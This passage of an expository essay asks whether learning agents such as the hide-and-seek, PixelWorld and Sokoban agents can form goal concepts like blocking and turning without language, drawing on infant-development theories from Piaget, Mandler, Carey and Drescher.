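# Whether learning agents can acquire goal concepts from interaction without language

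## The question, and what counts as having a concept

Goal concepts are the general ideas people use to understand purposeful action, such as turning towards something, blocking its way, or trying to get somewhere and arriving. Some psychologists and linguists hold that infants form these ideas before they speak, out of simple spatial patterns called image schemas. *Acting Up* (Pezzulo, Vosgerau and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of this view that puts action first, in which children learn to predict and control their surroundings by mastering the regular ways their movements change what they see and feel. Artificial learning agents also improve by acting and observing the results, and engineers can train them without text. Whether these agents can form the same concepts is an open question, partly because it is hard to say what would show that they had.

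*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates the difficulty. Two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among walls, rooms and movable boxes. Hiders earned reward for staying out of the seekers' sight, not for touching boxes. After roughly 25 million games, they were moving boxes to wall themselves in, and some barricaded doors.

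Anyone watching would say that the hiders block the door, but two accounts fit the behaviour. The network may represent the idea of one thing preventing another from getting through, which would apply equally to a fallen tree across a road. Or training may have left only a habit of pushing a box into a gap when the game has just begun and the box is near the gap. Both would look the same and earn the same reward in the training game.

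### How a learning agent works

The hide-and-seek agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which repeats a loop. At each step the world is in some state *s*. The agent receives an observation *o*, usually of only part of that state, and takes an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a numerical reward. Each hider's reward was +1 while the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them.

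The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(*a*|*o*), which gives the probability of taking action *a* on receiving observation *o*. A neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network to make actions more likely if they tend to lead to more reward.

Reward often comes long after the action that earned it. A game of hide-and-seek lasted 240 steps, and for the first 40% of them the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything, yet this was when hiders did much of their building. What makes such unpaid work learnable is an estimate of value, the total reward to expect from a state onwards:

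V(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Baker and colleagues trained a second network to estimate this value. A state with a sealed door has a higher value than one with an open door, so the push that seals it gets credit before any reward arrives.

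A goal-conditioned agent has a policy with one more input, π(*a*|*o*, *g*), where *g* specifies a goal, for instance as a location or a picture of the desired result. Changing *g* makes the same network pursue a different goal. The hiders had no such input, so whatever aim they had was fixed in the network by training.

### Three things called a goal

Much confusion comes from using one word for what the designer rewards, what the agent pursues, and the idea of pursuing anything at all.

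The rewarded goal is the state for which the designer's formula gives reward, such as hiders being out of sight. The pursued goal is the state the agent's behaviour tends towards, and returns to when something gets in the way. To find it, an observer has to change the circumstances and see where the agent ends up. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that trained agents put killing enemies ahead of the rescue. The game also gives points for punching monkeys, so the agents were arguably pursuing the rewarded goal, which differed from what a human player takes the game to be about.

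Saying that a machine pursues a goal requires few philosophical assumptions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that ascribing goals to AI systems is less controversial than ascribing beliefs, because people do not usually think that having a goal requires a mind.

The concept of a goal is the general idea of trying to achieve something. It covers other people's efforts as well as one's own, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. An agent could pursue many different goals without having this concept, just as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without any idea of trying.

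### Concepts, skills and discriminations

Philosophers have taken concepts to be mental representations, abilities or abstract objects, the three main options in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Cognitive scientists mostly take the first view. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thought. That is a demanding standard for an infant, and applying it to a machine requires first settling whether machines are conscious. Researchers who study animals often require only behaviour that generalises across a whole category.

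A definition between these two works for both infants and machines. A concept is a representation (an internal state that stands for something) that applies to new cases that look different from earlier ones, combines with other concepts, and guides what the agent does or expects.

Having a concept requires more than perceptual discrimination. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as different sounds, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a listener can do this without having any representation of /r/ that could be used in a thought. Having a concept also requires more than skill, the ability to bring about a result in familiar conditions.

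Hay, Stark and colleagues (2018), at the company Vicarious, built PixelWorld, a small grid world that illustrates the difference. An agent moves around the grid and sees only the 3×3 patch of pixels around itself. Some agents learned to signal whether they were inside a container, and others learned to get inside one. For comparison, an image-recognition network that saw the whole grid learned to classify the same scenes. It did reasonably well overall but worse than the agents on containment, and it could not enter a container. Vicarious' *From Action to Abstraction* (2018) argues that understanding containment includes telling containers from other things, putting things in, taking them out, and anticipating what will happen.

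The PixelWorld agents had part of that. One task placed an agent between an intact container and a similar object with a hole in it. Agents that could call on simpler behaviours learned earlier, such as checking for a corner, ended up inside the intact container in 82% of trials under the best hand-designed sequence of lessons. Agents trained on the task alone did so in 48% of trials. Both figures are for the best of five training runs. This is a flexible skill and may also be a concept, but success at the task is not enough to show that it is.

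*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that a mind can have a concept to some degree, which depends on how much information it still needs to pick the concept out, relative to the concept's total information. On this account, an agent could have half of the concept of blocking, rather than all or none of it.

### Four tests

Four tests follow from the definition. Applied to an agent that has learned to push a box against a door, they look like this:

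| Test | What the researcher does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to new appearances | Replaces the box and door with a barrel and a gap in a fence | The agent rolls the barrel into the gap | The agent ignores the barrel |
| Use for self and others | Lets the agent watch a box close off another agent's path | It predicts that the other agent will stop or go round | It predicts that the other agent will carry straight on |
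| Recombination | Sets a task that joins blocking to something learned separately, such as climbing ramps | The agent blocks the foot of a ramp | The agent needs millions of new games to learn this |
| Causal use | Alters the activity inside the network that seems to stand for "blocked" | The agent treats an open door as shut | Behaviour stays the same |

Many capable agents fail on transfer. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and trained agents use that paddle to judge where the ball is. They play worse when the opponent is hidden or stands still. Blüml and colleagues made many such changes, most of which simplify or recolour a game, and compared agents with about 130 ordinary players on 15 games. People did better on 13 of the altered games. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learned from the screen image alone, but it still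 lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, since the people had a lifetime of experience with moving objects and each agent had seen only one unvarying game. Vicarious points out that its own agents need to train in many different environments, because otherwise they have no way to tell which features matter to the concept. The Atari results therefore show that an agent can score highly without having concepts, but they leave open what more varied training would produce.

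Researchers have paid less attention to whether an agent can apply a concept to other things as well as to itself. In PixelWorld, the tasks about being inside something all concern the agent's own body, so an agent could master them all without acquiring a concept that applies to a ball in a box.

Recombination has a longer history as a criterion for having a concept. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed that anyone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G. The PixelWorld agents do build complex behaviours out of simpler ones. When the researchers removed the basic movements and left only the previously learned behaviours, success at bringing about a concept fell only from 74.5% to 71.6%. But people had chosen which behaviours each agent could use, and each new combination needed its own training. A few successful combinations would prove little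 anyway. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) revisits Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's argument from the 1980s that nothing in a neural network makes it behave systematically, whereas a system built on symbols does so unless it is specially designed not to. The paper points out that they never denied that a network could behave systematically. A test should therefore examine the whole pattern of combinations, including those that nobody trained.

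### Looking inside the network

Causal use is the one test that outward behaviour cannot settle. Researchers usually begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some feature from a network's internal activity. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. They tested whether the network represented, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). At each square the network has 32 activity values, *g*. For each possible answer *k*, the probe learns 32 weights, *w*ₖ, and computes the score *w*ₖ·*g*. It predicts the answer with the highest score. These probes did far better than probes that received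 only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the answer and the probe was only reading it.

A probe may read information that the network itself doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, includes this caution in its account of probing. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports experiments in which many of the features that a probe relied on had little influence on behaviour. For this reason, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats intervention (changing the network's activity and observing what it does) as an important check on any probe.

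Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights back into the network:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

Researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Using vectors from trained probes, they changed the network's activations to mark squares on the short route as "never" and to mark the start of the long route with a direction. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and, in levels that tested box routes, pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the effect on boxes was much weaker, with rates of 56.2% for trained probes and 31.5% for untrained ones.

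Other work on Sokoban networks supports this, with qualifications. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that most of its probes had little causal effect and only the probe for box directions had a strong effect. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) disrupted 59 channels that appeared to carry planned paths, and the network's solve rate dropped by 57.6%.

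This is good evidence that these networks represent where boxes will go and that this representation steers the agent, but it is weaker evidence that they have a concept. Bush and colleagues use "concept" for any mapping from inputs to a fixed set of classes, and the concepts they studied apply to squares on a Sokoban board. Their agent did adapt its plans to levels with extra boxes and to walls that appeared partway through, but nobody has shown that it would recognize a blocked path outside Sokoban.

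### Three grades of "without language"

"Without language" can describe an agent's use, training, or design, and systems that meet one of these conditions often fail another. In use, it means that nobody instructs the agent in words while it acts. In training, it means that the agent has not learned from text or speech. In design, it means that the agent's makers have not built in categories that serve the same purpose as words.

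PixelWorld agents meet the conditions on use and training: all they ever receive is nine colour values and the results of behaviours they have already learned. They fail the condition on design, because of how Hay and colleagues computed the reward. For the task of getting into a container, the program checked at every step whether this formula was true:

∃*x*. container(*x*) ∧ inside-supported(self, *x*)

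The formula holds when the agent is inside a container and resting on it. The agent never receives the formula, but it earns its reward only if it signals success while the formula holds. The researchers therefore drew the line between containers and everything else, and the agent learned to find it through interaction. In hide-and-seek, the researchers built concepts into the network's inputs and the available actions. The network received boxes, ramps and other agents as separate types of thing, each with a position and a velocity, and one action locked an object in place, so a hider did not have to discover that the world contains objects or that some of them can be fixed in place.

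A fair standard allows built-in biases as general as those infants start with, but rules out ready-made categories such as "container". Pezzulo and colleagues, for example, cite newborns who follow a face-like pattern of blobs for longer than the same blobs upside down. Even the structure this standard allows can explain much of an agent's performance. The Atari agents that learned from raw pixels come closest to having a design free of language, and they did badly on transfer. Agents that received a list of the objects on the screen were unaffected by changes of colour, but their designers had already identified the objects for them.

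A recent rerun of hide-and-seek shows why training also matters. In *AgentGarten* (2026), a hider moves a barrier panel to block an entrance, much as the 2019 agents did. But this hider is a pretrained system that acts by writing short Python programs and saves what it learns in skill files. It may well have a concept of blocking, but any such concept could have come from the text and code it was pretrained on, so its success is not evidence about what interaction alone can teach.

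The answer matters to anyone who wants to give an objective to an agent that can't take instructions in words. They have to convey it through a reward, a demonstration or a picture of the result, and each of these covers only a few cases. For example, someone who rewards an agent for blocking a doorway with boxes probably wants nothing to get through. An agent that has learned only to block doorways will leave a window open, and one that has formed a different idea, such as that boxes belong against walls, will move them there and still let an intruder in.

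## How concepts might form before language

Infants are in much the same position as an agent learning without language. They see a limited number of doors, cups and reaching hands, and nobody can explain anything to them in words, yet within about a year they seem to have concepts that apply to new cases. Psychologists disagree about whether these concepts come mainly from acting, watching or evolution, and each view implies something different about what an artificial agent would need.

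### Piaget: concepts grow out of action

The psychologist Jean Piaget held that infants have no concepts for about the first year and a half. They have sensorimotor schemes, routines that link a perception to an action, such as seeing a rattle and grasping it. An infant tries an existing scheme on new objects, adjusts it when it fails, and combines it with other schemes.

Concepts form once such routines can run without the movements. Piaget thought this happened mainly through imitation. Infants copy more and more complex actions until they can copy them internally, as mental images, which let them think about things that aren't there.

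In *How to Build a Baby*, the developmental psychologist Jean Mandler (1992) objects that Piaget leaves out the crucial step, which is how a child's mental picture of a cup becomes an idea of a kind of thing. Piaget's timetable also looks wrong. He took recall of absent things as a mark of conceptual thought and dated it to the middle of the second year, but later experiments found recall of absent objects or events at 8 months, and recall after a full day at 9 months. Some infants learning sign language use gestures to refer to things at 6 or 7 months, although researchers dispute whether these count as words. Infants of that age are still clumsy with objects and have barely begun to move around, so Mandler concludes that they learn a great deal by watching.

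These dates are stronger evidence against Piaget's timetable than against his mechanism. An 8-month-old has been reaching for things for some time and could have formed concepts by acting, only earlier than Piaget thought. One of his own observations suggests this. At 11 months, his daughter tried to copy his blinking by opening and closing her hand, then her mouth, and later by covering and uncovering her face with a pillow. Piaget could call this a scheme, but she was already applying it to things as different as a hand, a mouth and a pillow, and applying to different things is much of what a concept has to do.

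### Johnson and Lakoff: the body gives concepts their shape

The philosopher Mark Johnson and the linguist George Lakoff introduced the term "image schema" in books they published in 1987. They argued that concepts keep the shape of the bodily experiences they come from, rejecting the view that concepts are symbols that represent facts about a world independent of the mind. For example, a person's walks to different places share a pattern of starting somewhere, following a path and arriving. The mind keeps this pattern without the details and can then apply it to things that have no location, as when people speak of an approaching birthday.

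Mandler and Pagán Cánovas (2014), in *On defining image schemas*, accept much of this but think that Johnson and Lakoff did not separate what people see, what they do and what they feel while doing it. They also point out that linguists based their lists of schemas on adult speech, and that these lists don't fit infants. Linguists usually give the path schema a source as well as a goal, yet even 12-month-olds notice where a movement started only if the starting point is very conspicuous. Linguists also define a container as a bounded region of space, whereas infants care about things going in and coming out. Adult metaphors may preserve traces of early concepts, but we can't tell from them which concepts came first.

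### Mandler: concepts come from watching

Mandler proposes a mechanism she calls perceptual meaning analysis. It starts when something catches an infant's attention, usually by moving. The mechanism discards most of what the infant sees and recodes the rest as a rough spatial sketch. An infant who watches an apple go into a bowl may retain only a blob entering a roundish outline with an open top. The sketch is unconscious, but the infant can later use it to form a simple image, and so remember the event or work out where the apple is.

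Mandler illustrates the difference between seeing and analysing with an experience of her own. During a boring seminar she noticed that most people's ears are level with their eyes. She must have seen this all her life, but until then it had not been part of her concept of a face. Adults who notice something like this already have many concepts to express it with. Infants have to start with a few simple ones, and Mandler (2012), in *On the Spatial Foundations of the Conceptual System and Its Enrichment*, gives a tentative list of these primitives:

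- For movement: path, start of path, end of path, path to something, motion and blocked motion.
- For things and their relations: thing, contact, container, location, into, out of, behind, and link, which covers any contingent connection, such as one object chasing another.
- For visibility: moving into sight and moving out of sight.

Other early concepts are combinations of these:

| Concept | How Mandler builds it |
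|---|---|
| Animal | A thing that starts along a path without contact and links with other things, even at a distance |
| Inanimate thing | A thing that stays still, or starts to move only on contact, and does not link with others at a distance |
| Attachment | Contact without motion |
| Tight fit | Being in a container, with blocked motion |
| Goal-directed movement | Start of path, path to something, end of path and link |

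Some of the best evidence that young infants have concepts comes from their mistakes. At 2½ to 3 months, infants who watch an object pass behind a screen don't expect to see it through an opening in the screen, even a very wide one. By 3½ months they do. The younger infants seem to reason that anything that goes behind something else disappears. Visual habit can't easily explain this mistake, since they have often seen objects stay partly visible when passing behind others.

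Infants also group together things they can tell apart. At 3 months they can distinguish cats from dogs. Yet when researchers show 14-month-olds a toy dog having a drink and then offer them a dog and another animal to act out the scene, they choose between the two at random. Mandler infers that they are using a concept something like "animal", based on what animals do.

These experiments support the claim that infants have broad concepts based on events. They give less support to perceptual meaning analysis as the source of those concepts, because other mechanisms could produce the same expectations. The list of primitives also follows the findings rather than predicting them. Mandler counted animate motion as a primitive in 1992, dropped it in 2012, and restored it in the list she published with Pagán Cánovas in 2014.

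If Mandler is right, infants don't learn "container" or "blocked motion" from scratch, which complicates the standard that an agent should start without such ready-made categories. On her view, experience teaches infants how to combine and enrich the primitives on the list, and the idea of a goal is one of the combinations.

### Effort and trying come later

Every primitive on Mandler's list describes something an infant can see, and none describes force or a feeling of effort. Mandler and Pagán Cánovas therefore separate three kinds of structure that other writers had grouped together as image schemas. Spatial primitives are the basic pieces, such as path or blocked motion. Image schemas are simple events built from these primitives, such as a thing going into a container. Schematic integrations combine an image schema with something non-spatial, such as a feeling of force.

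Blocked motion illustrates how a bodily feeling can be joined to an event that an infant sees. A young infant sees a ball stop at a wall and represents the stopping. At around 7 or 8 months, infants start to crawl and meet things too heavy to move. When an infant pushes against one, the blocked movement occurs together with the strain, which Mandler calls "umph". After enough repetitions, remembering the event faintly revives the feeling. The representation still depends mostly on the event, because effort has no shape and nobody can picture it. For example, a person who imagines a car crash pictures the car crumpling but not the force.

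The concept of trying develops later still, at about 8 to 10 months according to Mandler. Infants are more likely to notice their effort when they reach for a bottle and fail to get it, since success gives them no reason to notice. They can make sense of the failure using the spatial idea of a path that doesn't reach its end.

From Johnson and Lakoff's perspective, this gives the body too small a role. They held that the experience of force structures many image schemas from the start, and without it the concept of blocking seems to lose much of its content. A ball may stop at a wall because the wall stops it, or because it ran out of speed just as it got there. The two events can look the same to someone who has only watched. The ball would otherwise have kept going only in the first case, and pushing against things is an obvious way to learn this difference.

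Mandler replies that nobody has shown that young infants perceive or think about force, so there is no need to assume they do. She acknowledges that the data on blocked motion don't show whether infants represent force, so her case rests on simplicity. Her theory gives the body a larger role for blind infants. They can use touch and sound but can't watch other people move along a path, so she expects them to understand goals only once they reach for things themselves. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier pointed out to her and Pagán Cánovas that an infant who first sees other things blocked has to apply that idea to its own movement before it can connect the idea with the feeling of pushing. That step may need its own explanation.

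This difference affects what a machine's sensors must provide. If Mandler is right, an agent could form its first ideas of path, contact and blockage from video. The hide-and-seek agents received such spatial information but nothing that corresponds to strain, so on her account they lacked the input needed for the later idea of trying.

### Core knowledge: some concepts come from evolution

Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, also developmental psychologists, think infants start with much more. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) describes three systems of core cognition, for objects, agents and number. Each depends on input analysers, mechanisms that pick out one kind of thing from perception, much as depth vision picks out distance. Carey calls a representation innate if its analyser is not learned.

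The analysers work like perception, but Carey regards their output as conceptual because infants use it so widely. For example, infants who watch crackers go into two buckets will crawl to the one with more. They have to keep the crackers in mind, compare the amounts and act on the result.

Most of the evidence comes from infants at least 2 months old for objects and 5 months old for agents, rather than from newborns. Carey grants that this leaves a lot of time for learning, so she relies on other arguments that these abilities are innate. Newly hatched chicks represent objects, which shows that evolution can produce such a capacity. In human infants, abilities that should take very different amounts of experience to learn appear at the same age. For example, by 2 months infants have seen objects disappear behind barriers thousands of times and have rarely seen one go into a container, yet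 they apply the same rules to both.

This is a good argument against infants learning each regularity separately, but a weaker one against a learner that first forms a general representation of objects from the common case and then applies it to the rare one. Mandler disputes the facts about causes. At 3 or 4 months, infants respond to one object knocking another into motion, but the earliest evidence that they see a cause behind a change of state, such as a box collapsing, is from 8 months, and then only when a hand is involved.

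Carey and Mandler disagree most sharply about agents. Carey argues that no combination of locations and paths amounts to a goal. A leaf in a stream may start moving without a visible push, go around several rocks and stop against a grating, but it is not trying to get there. Mandler agrees that spatial analysis cannot produce the idea of intention. She claims only that it produces an idea of "moving to" something, which infants apply to boxes as well as people. Intention comes later, when infants connect that idea with their own attempts and failures, and fully understanding it may require language.

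In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, a reply to her commentators, Carey (2011) accepts that perception could extract what several routes to the same endpoint have in common. But she asks what would make the result a representation of goal-directed action, and not just of a pattern of routes. Her answer is conceptual role, meaning the inferences and actions in which a representation takes part, and she thinks that some of this role is innate in infants.

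Conceptual role could also support Mandler's account. An infant might begin with a sketch of paths, use it to predict what someone will do when an obstacle is in the way, and later use it to make sense of a failed reach. The sketch would then play much of the role of the concept of a goal. But Mandler's "moving to" leaves out failed attempts, so it is at most an early version of that concept. Her argument that infants can form the full concept before language depends on their connecting the sketch with a feeling of trying. The studies of failed reaching that she cites test what infants understand about other people, and she acknowledges that these studies don't show when infants interpret their own failures.

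### Fodor's argument that concepts cannot be learned

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning could not produce most concepts at all. Laid out in steps, his argument runs:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it covers and test them against experience.
2. A learner can test only hypotheses that it is able to represent.
3. The correct hypothesis must contain either the concept itself or simpler concepts that define it.
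4. Most everyday concepts have no definition in simpler terms.
5. So for most everyday concepts, a learner would need the concept in order to learn it.

Carey gives an example that makes the second step plausible. Suppose a child hears the made-up word "blicket" and wonders whether it means animal, dog or dalmatian. The child can choose between these only if it already has all three concepts, so it learns only which one the word expresses. Fodor concluded, at least at one time, that every concept expressed by a single word is innate.

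One reply is to reject step 4 and build concepts from simpler parts. Margolis and Laurence (2011) note in *Beyond the building blocks model* that almost everyone in the debate, including Fodor's empiricist opponents, assumes that the simplest parts are innate. Mandler does too, building the concepts of animals and goals from a short innate list. This approach works reasonably well for the rough ideas of a 6-month-old but badly for adult concepts, and Carey doubts that anyone could express "cause", "good" or "dog" in perceptual terms.

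Others reject step 1. Margolis and Laurence describe a system for learning about new kinds of animal. When a person meets an unfamiliar animal, the system creates a new mental symbol, records what the animal looks like, and treats the animal as having some hidden nature that makes it the kind it is. The person never tests a hypothesis that contains the new concept, and needs no language. Margolis and Laurence also suggest that a mind could create a symbol with almost no content and gradually add information to it, as might happen when someone encounters an unfamiliar ritual. This second process looks more useful for concepts such as blocking, which is not a kind of animal. But Margolis and Laurence add that neither process is suited to the most demanding concepts.

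Training a neural network does not fit step 1 easily either. Training changes the network's connections by small amounts, and nothing in the network has to state a hypothesis about what blocking is. A defender of Fodor could correctly answer that the network's design fixes in advance everything it could come to represent, so in a sense all the hypotheses are there from the start. But this proves little, because the potential to represent blocking makes no difference to how an untrained network behaves. A defender could also say that training is merely a causal process and not learning. That would save the argument, but the argument would no longer show whether an agent can get a concept from interaction.

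In a more ambitious reply, Carey accepts that learning is broadly hypothesis testing but denies that the learner's stock of basic concepts is fixed. New ones can come from what she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her main example is counting. Soon after their second birthday, children can recite "one, two, three, four", but the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They then learn what "one" means, some months later "two", and after that "three" and "four". By about three and a half, they notice that each of these words means one more than the word before it, and they extend this to the whole list. The number words served as placeholders, symbols that the children could use before they understood them.

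Lance Rips and Susan Hespos object that if children can get from old concepts to new ones, it must be possible to translate the new into the old. Carey answers that children are constructing a new language rather than translating into one they already have. Shea (2011) suggests in *Acquiring a new concept is not explicable-by-content* that Carey escapes Fodor's paradox by rejecting the hidden assumption that psychology can explain a new concept only as something the learner inferred from earlier ones.

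Bootstrapping may well answer Fodor, but it doesn't explain how young infants acquire concepts, because Carey's placeholders are words, diagrams or mathematical symbols, and young infants have none of these. She writes that she knows of no proposal for how a creature without language could learn to represent objects, agency or causes from perception alone. Alison Gopnik, in *A unified account of abstract structure and conceptual change*, sees no need for such a sharp break between early and later learning, and argues that the same probabilistic learning is at work from the start. In one form of this learning, the learner posits hidden variables, which are unobserved causes that would explain a pattern in the data. Carey concedes that this could produce new concepts, but does not expect it to produce ones such as "goal" or "object". She also concedes that placeholders could in principle be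 private mental symbols, but she asks what would lead an infant to invent one and wants to see a worked example.

### Drescher's schema mechanism

In *Made-up minds*, Drescher (1991) presents something close to a worked example of how concepts might form before language. His program, the schema mechanism, is based on Piaget's theory and controls a simulated robot in a small grid world with a few objects. The robot can move its hand and shift its gaze. The program starts with simple actions and a set of items, each of which is on or off. One item might be on when the hand touches something, and another when something appears at a certain place in view.

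The program learns schemas, each made up of a context, an action and a result. One might be "if something is visible just in front of the hand (context), then moving the hand forward (action) leads to a feeling of touch (result)". A schema is a prediction of what would happen if the robot took the action, not an instruction to take it. Its reliability is the proportion of times the result follows when the robot takes the action in that context. In *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined*, Ramstad (1992) describes the learning as a continuous updating of statistics.

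The program begins with an action *a* and nothing else, and looks for results that follow it more often than they occur otherwise:

P(*r* | *a*) > P(*r* | not *a*)

Here P(*r* | *a*) is the probability that item *r* comes on just after action *a*. Moving the hand forward usually touches nothing, but it leads to touch more often than doing something else does. That is enough for the program to create a schema with touch as its result. The program then looks for an item *c* that makes the schema more reliable:

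P(*r* | *a*, *c*) > P(*r* | *a*, not *c*)

If touch follows more often when something is visible in front of the hand, the program creates a new schema with that condition as its context. Looking for the result first and its conditions second lets the program find results that are rare overall but reliable under the right conditions.

Sometimes no item will serve as the context. Suppose the robot is looking away and moves its hand to a certain spot. It sometimes touches something there, but it can't predict when from what it currently senses. Objects tend to stay where they are, though, so if the move led to touch a moment ago, it will probably do so again. The schema is therefore unreliable overall but consistent over short periods.

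Drescher's program treats this pattern as evidence of a condition it cannot observe, and creates a new item, which he calls a synthetic item, to represent that condition. At first the item means only "whatever makes this schema work". The program turns the item on after the schema succeeds and off after it fails, and stops relying on that setting after a while. The program can also learn what predicts the item, as it can for any other item. If seeing something at the spot usually means that reaching there will succeed, the program can learn to turn the item on when it sees something there. The item can stay on after the robot looks away, so the robot can reach for something it neither sees nor feels.

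In effect, the item has come to stand for an object at that spot. None of the original items had this meaning, and the program did not need a hypothesis about objects to create the new one. This directly challenges step 3 of Fodor's argument. It also suggests an answer to Carey's question about what would lead an infant to invent an empty symbol. The infant might do so when a prediction fails unpredictably over the long run but holds steady from one moment to the next. Carey could fairly reply that a single item is much simpler than the set of related placeholders children use for numbers.

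The program learned how its movements changed the position of its hand and gaze, and how to connect what it saw with what it touched. Drescher showed that it reproduced several early milestones in Piaget's account of how infants come to believe that objects persist. It stopped well short of the full idea, in which a child can follow one object through a series of hiding places, and Drescher only sketched how the mechanism might get further. Computation was part of the problem, because the program kept statistics on how every item related to every schema. The work multiplied as the numbers of items and schemas grew, and Drescher ran the program on a massively parallel computer.

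More fundamentally, the items do not generalise. The program has separate items for an object at one spot and an object at the next, and no variable that could stand for any object anywhere. The same limit would apply to blocking. If moving the hand forward usually worked but failed several times in a row at one spot, the program could use the same rule to create an item for the hidden condition that the way is clear. The robot would then have acquired, without words, an internal state that stands for an unblocked path. But that state would concern only one movement of its own hand at one place, so the robot could not use it to predict that another robot will have to stop.

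## Turning

Each item Drescher's program learned concerned one movement at one place. Turning is a good test of whether an agent can learn something more general, because a left turn changes what an agent faces in the same way in a kitchen as in a field.

Turning means changing direction relative to something fixed. An agent turns when its heading, the direction it faces, changes. An object turns when it rotates, as a wheel does, and a path turns when it bends. These often happen together, as when a cyclist rounds a corner, but they can also happen separately. A person on a swivel chair changes heading without going anywhere, and a crab can follow a bent path while facing the same way. Turning towards a target also reduces the angle between the heading and the target. An agent could handle one of these cases well without recognizing that the others are related to it.

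### Telling one's own turn from the room's

Suppose an observer in a closed room sees everything slide to the left. Either the observer turned right or the whole room turned left, and both produce the same series of images. People usually know which happened, partly because canals in the inner ear, which a camera lacks, respond when the head starts or stops rotating.

In *Science and Hypothesis*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré considers a broader version of this problem. He asks how we can tell whether an object has moved or changed in itself, since we get only a change in our sensations either way. He answers that we can undo some changes by moving. If an object drifts to one side, moving the eye brings its image back to the same point on the retina. He classes the changes we can undo this way as changes of position, and the rest as changes of state. We recognise our own movements because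 they are voluntary and come with sensations in the muscles. A being that could not move could not undo any changes, so it would have no reason to separate the two kinds, and Poincaré concludes that it could never acquire the idea of space.

Another of his examples compares a turning ball with a liquid that changes colour. The ball is blue on one side and red on the other, and the liquid, in a round vase, changes from blue to red through a chemical reaction. In both cases the observer sees blue give way to red, but only in the case of the ball can he see the blue again by walking round to the other side. If a ball that is yellow on one side and green on the other turns from yellow to green, the same walk brings the yellow side back into view. This is why we say that the two balls made the same turn, although their colours have nothing in common.

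A motionless being could learn by watching to tell changes that reverse from changes that don't. If the ball kept turning, blue would keep returning, whereas the liquid would stay red. But this wouldn't teach the being to recognize turning, because a lamp that flashes blue and red also keeps returning to blue without turning.

Poincaré's argument suggests a rule for the observer in the closed room. If the view slides when the observer tries to turn, the observer probably turned, and if the view slides when the observer does nothing, something else probably caused it. The rule fails if somebody turns the observer without it feeling anything. The observer also learns only its direction relative to the room, since the images would be the same if the room and everything in it were slowly rotating together.

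### Finding a hidden heading

A small example shows how an agent could go from such regularities to a representation of its own heading. The agent stands in the middle of a square room and sees only the wall in front of it. It can turn 90 degrees left or right, or step forward. One wall has a door, the opposite wall has a window, and the other two are blank.

| Heading (hidden from the agent) | View | View after a left turn | View after a right turn |
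|---|---|---|---|
| North | Door | Blank | Blank |
| West | Blank | Window | Door |
| South | Window | Blank | Blank |
| East | Blank | Door | Window |

By trying things out, the agent finds that a left turn undoes a right turn and that four left turns restore any view. It has found a very small example of what mathematicians call a group, which means roughly that any two turns combine into another and each has one that undoes it. Poincaré notes that displacements in general form a group.

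It also runs into a problem. When it faces a blank wall, a left turn sometimes leads to the door and sometimes to the window, and nothing in the view tells it which to expect. Its recent history does. If it reached the blank wall by turning left from the door, another left turn always leads to the window. If it got there by turning right from the door, a left turn always leads back to the door. So the agent needs two internal states for what looks like one view, and four altogether. It can number them *h* = 0, 1, 2, 3 in the order in which left turns reach them:

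left: *h* → *h* + 1 (mod 4)
right: *h* → *h* − 1 (mod 4)

Here "mod 4" means that counting goes back to 0 after 3. Stepping forward leaves *h* alone and changes the agent's position *p*:

forward: *p* → *p* + *d*(*h*)

where *d*(*h*) is one step in direction *h*. This makes a prediction that the agent can check. Two left turns, a step forward and two more left turns should undo an earlier step, as long as nothing is in the way.

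The variable *h* functions as a heading, although nobody has told the agent that it is one and the choice of which direction gets the number 0 is arbitrary. Any system that reliably predicts the next view in this room must track something equivalent, because the current view alone isn't enough to predict the next one. However, the system might only have learned four facts about one room. To have learned heading in general, it must be able to use the same variable in a room with different walls.

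The agent in this example also gets a lot of help. Its designer supplied exact quarter turns as ready-made actions, so the agent never has to discover that its body can turn.

### What the interaction theorem proves

A mathematical result makes part of Poincaré's point precise. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, study representations that keep independent features of the world in separate parts. They use a definition based on symmetries, which are changes that affect some features of the world and leave others alone. If *w* is a state of the world, *g* is such a change and *f* is the representation, the definition requires that

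*f*(*g*·*w*) = *g*·*f*(*w*)

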